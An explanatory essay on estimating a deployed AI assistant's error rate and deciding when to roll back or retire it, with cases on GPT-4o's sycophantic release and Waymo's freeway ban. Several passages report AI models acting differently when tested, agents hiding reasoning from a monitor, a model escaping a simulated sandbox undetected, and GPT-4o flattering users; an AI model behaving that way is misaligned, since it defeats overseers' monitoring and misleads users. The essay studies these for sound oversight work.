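How the company should read the record depends on whether the assistant behaved better or worse in tests than it does in use. If it behaved better, a prior of 2% taken from those tests is too low, and a record of 4% may be its normal rate. If it behaved worse, the prior is too high, and even a record of 2% could mean that something has gone wrong.

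The evidence doesn't give the company a correction to apply. A model can recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway. In Kaplan's experiment, the questions that looked most like tests shifted no more or less than the others. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal states linked its awareness of a test to a particular choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The report gives little or no indication of whether that awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. None of these studies measures the effect on an assistant that answers routine questions about refunds.

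### Correcting for missed errors

One reply is to compare two versions of a model on the same questions with the same judge. Kaplan argues that the judge doesn't have to be more capable than the model, because its biases cancel as long as they stay the same. They do cancel when nothing has changed, but if the judge misses half the errors of both versions, a rise from 2% to 4% looks like a rise from 1% to 2%. The company would still see the doubling, but it would need about twice as many conversations to be sure, and it would underestimate the cost of the extra errors by half. A comparison also can't reveal a fault that both versions share or one that the judge never recognises.

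Random audits can address both the level of errors and the change in that level. The company picks some conversations at random after they have ended and has an expert check them thoroughly, so the assistant can't know in advance which ones count. Random selection also avoids the opposite bias, which arises when reviewers mostly read conversations that led to complaints. But the assistant may know that someone could be watching at any time. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when they were told about a monitor.

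Suppose the expert rereads 50 of the 384 conversations that the reviewers passed and finds two errors. That suggests the reviewers missed about 15 errors among the 384, which would raise the estimated overall error rate from 4% to 7.8%. Because the audit is so small, the 95% interval for the overall rate runs from about 4.5% to 17%. Audits are nearly useless for the rarest failures, since 50 conversations have only a 0.5% chance of including a leak that happens once in 10,000. They also don't help with outcomes that the expert can't see yet.

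The company can instead include the detection rate, d, in its credibility model. If the true error rate is p, reviewers will record errors at a rate of about d × p, so dividing the recorded rate by d corrects it on average. It also magnifies the noise. The Bühlmann constant becomes

K = (variance of one recorded outcome) / (d² × a)

where a is still the variance between deployments' true rates. At a detection rate of 50%, K rises from 783 to 1,583. The 16 recorded errors stand for a rate of 8%, the record's weight falls to 0.20, and the estimate is 0.20 × 8% + 0.80 × 2%, or 3.2%.

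This assumes the 2% prior is correct. If reviewers also missed half the errors in the earlier deployments, the true mean was 4% and the true spread was 1 point.

| Errors noticed in earlier deployments | Errors noticed now | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 2.7% |
| All | Half | 3.2% |
| Half | Half | 5.4% |

The record can't show which row is right, because the recorded error rate depends only on the product d × p. The company has to measure d separately, for example by planting conversations with known errors among those the reviewers check. If the reviewers notice 25 of 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for d is about 36% to 64%. A recorded error rate of 2% could then mean a true rate from 3.1% to 5.6%, even after a million conversations. Planting more errors would narrow that range.

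Researchers already measure detection this way. AISI checked one of its cheating-detection monitors against examples people had identified by hand, and still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Kaplan's classifier for medical advice recognised 77% of answers known to be harmful and never marked a correct one as harmful. The 54% of answers marked harmful in the last row of his results would therefore mean that about 70% were harmful, if the classifier did equally well on the models' own answers. It may not have, because the known answers came from a published dataset. The company's planted errors could similarly be easier to spot than real ones, and it would then overestimate d and still underestimate the error rate.

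The detection rate can also change when the model does. AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the least protected version, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and they combine skill at getting out with skill at avoiding the monitor. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Still, a company can't assume that a detection rate measured on last year's assistant holds for this year's. It would have to plant new errors after every update, and those errors would have to resemble the mistakes of a model it has hardly seen in use.

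## Choosing to keep, restrict, update or retire

Even if its reviewers caught every error, the company would have only an estimate and would still have to decide what to do. Bühlmann's weight minimizes the expected squared error. By that measure, an estimate one point too low is as bad as one that is one point too high. The formula also has no term for the company's possible actions or their costs.

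### What each action costs

Suppose the company expects 10,000 conversations over the next week and an error costs $50 on average, ten times as much as in the retraining example. It could keep the assistant as it is. It could pay people $12,000 to check every answer before it goes out, which would remove 80% of the errors. Or it could spend $5,000 to roll back to the previous version, which has an error rate of 2%. The table compares the costs of these options under two estimates of the current assistant's error rate, both from the same record. The estimate is 2.9% if we assume the assistant still resembles earlier deployments, and 9.6% if we allow for a sudden change.

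| Action | Calculation | Cost at 2.9% | Cost at 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10,000 × rate × $50 | $14,500 | $48,000 |
| Human review | $12,000 + 20% of the cost of keeping | $14,900 | $21,600 |
| Rollback | $5,000 + 10,000 × 2% × $50 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

At an error rate of 3%, keeping the assistant, rolling back and reviewing every answer for the whole week each cost $15,000. Keeping the assistant is cheapest below that rate and rolling back is cheapest above it, so reviewing every answer is never cheaper than both alternatives.

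An estimate that is too low costs the company far more than one that is too high. If the company believes 2.9% and the truth is 9.6%, it keeps the assistant and loses $33,000 compared with rolling back. If it believes 9.6% and the truth is 2.9%, it rolls back and loses $500 compared with keeping the assistant. The company should therefore keep the assistant only if it is more than 98.5% sure that the true figure is 2.9% rather than 9.6%.

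The credibility estimate is still useful here when cost is proportional to the error rate, because the expected cost then depends only on the average of the possible rates, which is the estimate that minimises squared error. It can lead to a poor decision when it leaves out a serious possibility or when costs aren't proportional.

### Causes, reviewers and rare disasters

The $15,000 for rollback assumes that the fault came with the new version. If the refund policy has changed and neither version knows about it, the old version will give the same wrong answers. At 9.6%, the company would then pay $5,000 for the rollback and still lose $48,000 to errors. Let q be the probability that the new version is to blame. The expected cost of rollback is

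$53,000 − $38,000 × q

This is lower than the $21,600 for human review only if q is above about 83%. The company can check this cheaply by giving the previous version the 100 questions on which the assistant made ten errors. If the old version gets the same ten wrong, rolling back won't help.

The cost of human review also depends on the assumption that reviewers catch 80% of errors. If they catch only half, review costs $36,000 at an error rate of 9.6%. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes rules for turning test results into decisions about AI systems. Under these rules, an operator gets credit for human oversight only after measuring it with planted errors at a realistic workload, and only if the reviewer has the power to block or reverse an action.

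Leaks don't fit in the table. Suppose a leak costs $500,000 and one version leaks in 1 more conversation per 100,000 than another. Over 10,000 conversations, that adds $50,000 to the expected cost, more than any figure in the table, yet reviewers would need to read hundreds of thousands of conversations to detect the difference. Srivastava therefore keeps expected loss separate from the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, and doesn't accept a low figure for the first as a substitute for the second. A company that couldn't survive a large leak has to limit what the assistant can do, whatever the expected loss.

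### The value of waiting

The company could look for more evidence before choosing. Its reviewers read only 100 conversations a week, so thousands of recent ones are unread. Suppose the true error rate is either 2% or 10%, and reviewers can read 100 of the unread conversations in a day for $120. They would find six or more errors 94% of the time if the rate were 10%, but less than 2% of the time if it were 2%. The company could wait for the result and roll back if they found at least six.

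It could also have people check every answer for that day, at a seventh of the weekly price. This would protect most customers in the meantime and produce about 1,400 checked conversations, enough to leave hardly any doubt about which rate was right. The table gives the expected cost of each plan over the week, assuming the old version doesn't have the fault.

| Chance that the rate is 10% | Keep | Roll back now | Read 100, then decide | Check everything for a day, then decide |
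|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $12,000 | $15,000 | $10,800 | $10,900 |
| 20% | $18,000 | $15,000 | $12,700 | $11,800 |
| 50% | $30,000 | $15,000 | $16,400 | $13,600 |
| 94% | $47,600 | $15,000 | $21,800 | $16,300 |

If the company could not wait, it should roll back whenever the chance of a 10% rate was above 12.5%, which is Katz's threshold with these costs. If it can do a day of full checking first, rolling back at once is best only when that chance is above about 72%. Human review was never the cheapest choice for a whole week, but as a temporary measure it is the best of the four plans when the chance is between about 6% and 72%.

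The gain depends on how quickly the review is done. At their usual pace of 100 a week, reviewers would have the answer only after all 10,000 conversations had taken place, too late to save any of that money. Waiting also makes more sense when the action would be hard to undo. Rollback is usually reversible, so there is less reason to delay it. A company that suspects a leak should close off the customer records before investigating, because a leak can't be undone.

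### When retirement beats any update

An update takes time, and the errors continue until it is ready. The company can avoid most of them by rolling back first and installing the update later. If engineers need the time in which n conversations take place, rolling back first saves money when

n × (current rate − old rate) × $50 > $5,000

At 9.6%, this is true once n exceeds about 1,320 conversations, which is less than a day's traffic. If the update will take longer than that, the company should retire the current version immediately, however good the update is, because it can install the same update either way. At 2.9%, n must exceed about 11,100, or nearly eight days of traffic, so the company could leave the assistant running while it makes a quick correction.

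Retiring a model without replacing it needs a stronger reason. Suppose a person costs $4 more per conversation than the assistant and makes errors in 1% of conversations. Four dollars is 8% of the cost of an error. On top of the person's 1% error rate, that makes 9% the break-even point, so the company should hand all the work back to people only if no version of the assistant can get its error rate below 9%.

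When a dangerous function needs repair, the cost of proving that the repair works can matter more than the cost of the repair itself. In the earlier example of a leak in conversation 200, the company needed about 4,500 further clean conversations after the repair. Reading them at $1.20 each would cost $5,400. Suppose that letting the assistant open customer records saves the company $400 a week, and that the company will replace the assistant in ten weeks. The function would then save only $4,000 more, so the company should withdraw it and keep the rest of the assistant, even if the repair would be free and perfect.

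### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI tried a flattering version of GPT-4o in an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to the new and old versions, including their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The users who tried it approved of it, but some expert testers were uneasy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the new version, a decision the company later called wrong.

OpenAI had also added the same kind of ratings to the new version's training, to reward answers that users liked. It believes this helped weaken the reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The test therefore measured whether users liked a model that OpenAI had trained partly to please them. A larger test would have raised the credibility weight on the result, but it would not have been better evidence about sycophancy.

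Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for model behaviour has a section on avoiding sycophancy. But no release test measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests of false statements and deception more to track progress. The testers' unease was not backed by an error count or a measure of exposure, so no credibility formula could have given it a weight.

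Comparing the harm from a delay with the harm from a bad release could have justified holding the GPT‑4o update back. Before a release, waiting mainly delays the new version's improvements. If a bad release would do twenty times as much damage as a delay, a 5% chance that the testers' concerns are right is enough to justify waiting. After the release, waiting to act was more harmful because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

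OpenAI then acted in roughly the order that follows from the calculations above. It first made a quick change to the system prompt to reduce the harm, then rolled the model back fully, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. It was still working out the causes afterwards, but it didn't need a full explanation before going back to the previous version, which was available and known to behave better.

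OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It says it will act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. That gives testers something close to a veto, which will probably stop some harmless releases too.

### Waymo's freeways in November 2026

California's case against Waymo concerned one use of a system whose overall record was excellent. By Waymo's count, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is about 180 such crashes instead of about 1,020, or 82% fewer. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study found 1.28 crashes per million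 miles against 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles.

But the cars kept driving into roadworks on freeways. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents in federal records, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May, made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

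The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the cars kept running on ordinary streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week.

The overall record was weak evidence about this danger. Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers exclude freeways. The company says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't show up in a crash rate. If one of the cars had injured a road worker, the rate would have risen from 0.670 to about 0.674 per million miles. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer also told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make the old miles hard to interpret, and Jang raises the same objection.

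The DMV gave most weight to the fact that the earlier repair had failed. Its spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the cars had kept entering active construction zones even after the restrictions and corrections that followed similar incidents on 18 May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. This resembles Littlewood and Wright's rule, which does not assume in advance that a fix has worked. Waymo can still test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect that evidence without sending driverless cars past road crews.

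The DMV had only recently gained the power to act so narrowly. Rules adopted on 28 April let it limit a company's locations, speeds, weather conditions or fleet size, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A limit on fleet size would have reduced the number of incursions without preventing them. Srivastava makes the same distinction for AI systems in general. Showing a faulty assistant to 5% of customers limits the scale of the harm, but those customers face the same risk as before. If the possible consequences are severe, he wants a control that blocks the path to harm and doesn't depend on the model.

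Waymo calls the episodes "largely isolated incidents", and it could argue that the ban carries risks too. Some passengers will presumably take human-driven cars on the freeway instead, and human drivers also hit road workers. The DMV's statement doesn't compare the two risks, and Waymo's published record isn't enough to compare them because its benchmarks leave out freeways. The ban is easier to defend because it is reversible and leaves most of the service running.

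### What official rules ask

American banks have some of the oldest rules for managing models. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced new guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) on 17 April 2026. The guidance was issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the federal deposit insurer, and replaces guidance from 2011. It covers how banks should test models before use, monitor them and compare their outputs with what happened, including models bought from suppliers. It is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it.

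The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", so it covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not a support assistant like the invented company's. The agencies plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models. American Banker argues that the exclusion doesn't excuse inaction in the meantime, because existing risk-management expectations still apply.

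Some of the guidance would suit these systems anyway. The Federal Reserve warns that even a sound and accurate model can be very risky if a bank misuses it. It also tells banks to assess the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods, which would include several assistants built on one supplier's model. It asks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get the model changed.

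The US Food and Drug Administration deals with updates more directly, by letting the maker of a medical device that uses AI submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed tests. A change outside the plan may need a new review. Under a similar plan, the invented company would decide what counts as a successful update before seeing the results.

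The European Union's AI Act puts more emphasis on how a system performs in use. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, following a written plan. If the provider finds that the system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. The organisation using the system must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. An ordinary support assistant would probably not count as high-risk, though one that decided who could get credit might.

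American actuaries follow Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25 when they use credibility. It leaves the choice of formula to professional judgement, but the actuary should consider whether the method will give reasonable results and suits its purpose. Other experience used in the estimate should resemble the experience being assessed. If it doesn't and can't be adjusted, the actuary shouldn't use it. An operator could apply that test to a prior taken from an earlier model. However, the standard covers only the quality of the estimate and sets no error rate that would justify withdrawing a model.

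None of these rules sets a general error rate at which an operator must retire a model. They mostly require someone to have a plan, monitor the results and be able to act, and they leave the threshold to the people who know the consequences of an error.

### Release gates and evidence that expires

Chishti proposes that operators set such thresholds themselves and block any update that fails them. The operator first writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements, and then tests each kind of risk separately. In an example for a programming assistant, more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and there must be no security violations.

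The proposal comes with only a small manual trial, which ran 25 prompts three to five times each across seven Claude models. The trial found the most changes in structured output. Some models returned empty results or added unrequested explanations. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. Chishti suspects a silent change by the provider, although some answers also varied from run to run.

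The trial's thresholds were based on intuition, and random variation makes any such threshold unreliable in small tests. The support company would have this problem if it ran 100 test conversations on each update and required more than 95% correct answers.

| True error rate of the update | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 2% | 95% |
| 3% | 82% |
| 4% | 63% |
| 10% | 2% |

The gate would stop nearly every disastrous update but let through most of those that only doubled the error rate. An update could pass 100 tests without a security violation and still have a true violation rate of up to 3%. A gate of this size can catch large faults, but the operator needs monitoring after release to find smaller ones. A gate also can't stop a change the provider makes without notice unless the operator keeps running the tests.

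Srivastava adds that the evidence behind a decision should have an expiry date, and that a change to the system should invalidate only the evidence that depends on it. The operator states in advance how much each piece of evidence depends on the model, the prompt, the tools and other components. The size of a change then determines what to do:

| Size of the change | Evidence depends heavily on the component | Depends on it somewhat | Hardly depends on it |
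|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | A person checks that the evidence still holds | Nothing | Nothing |
| Minor | Repeat the test | A person checks | Nothing |
| Major | Stop relying on the evidence | Repeat the test | A person checks |

If the company's supplier replaced the model, the old model's record of correct refund answers would become invalid, but a test showing that a separate program blocks refunds over $100 would still count. This scheme is a rougher version of the discount on old data, with four levels instead of a number between 0 and 1, but it is easier to use when nobody knows how much updates usually change the error rate. Srivastava acknowledges that many tiny changes can add up to a major one without triggering a retest. The levels are only suggested defaults, and nobody has yet tested whether the scheme leads to better decisions.

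### How AI companies retire models

Emergency rollbacks like GPT-4o's are unusual. AI companies mostly retire models because newer ones have replaced them, and they announce the date in advance. Anthropic, for instance, calls a model deprecated when it still works but has a retirement date, and retired when it is no longer available. It has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.

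Retiring a model can harm users even when the replacement scores better on tests. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying users within days, after many had complained. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' warning. Retirement can disrupt the habits and software that people have built around the old model, and the $5,000 for a rollback in the invented example may not cover that disruption.

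Retirement doesn't have to destroy the model. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as Anthropic exists. Anthropic could therefore bring a retired model back, but a customer can't roll back to a model that its supplier no longer runs. The invented company should therefore check how long its previous version will remain available. If the supplier has already given 60 days' notice of that version's retirement, rolling back gives the company less than nine weeks to correct the new assistant or find another.
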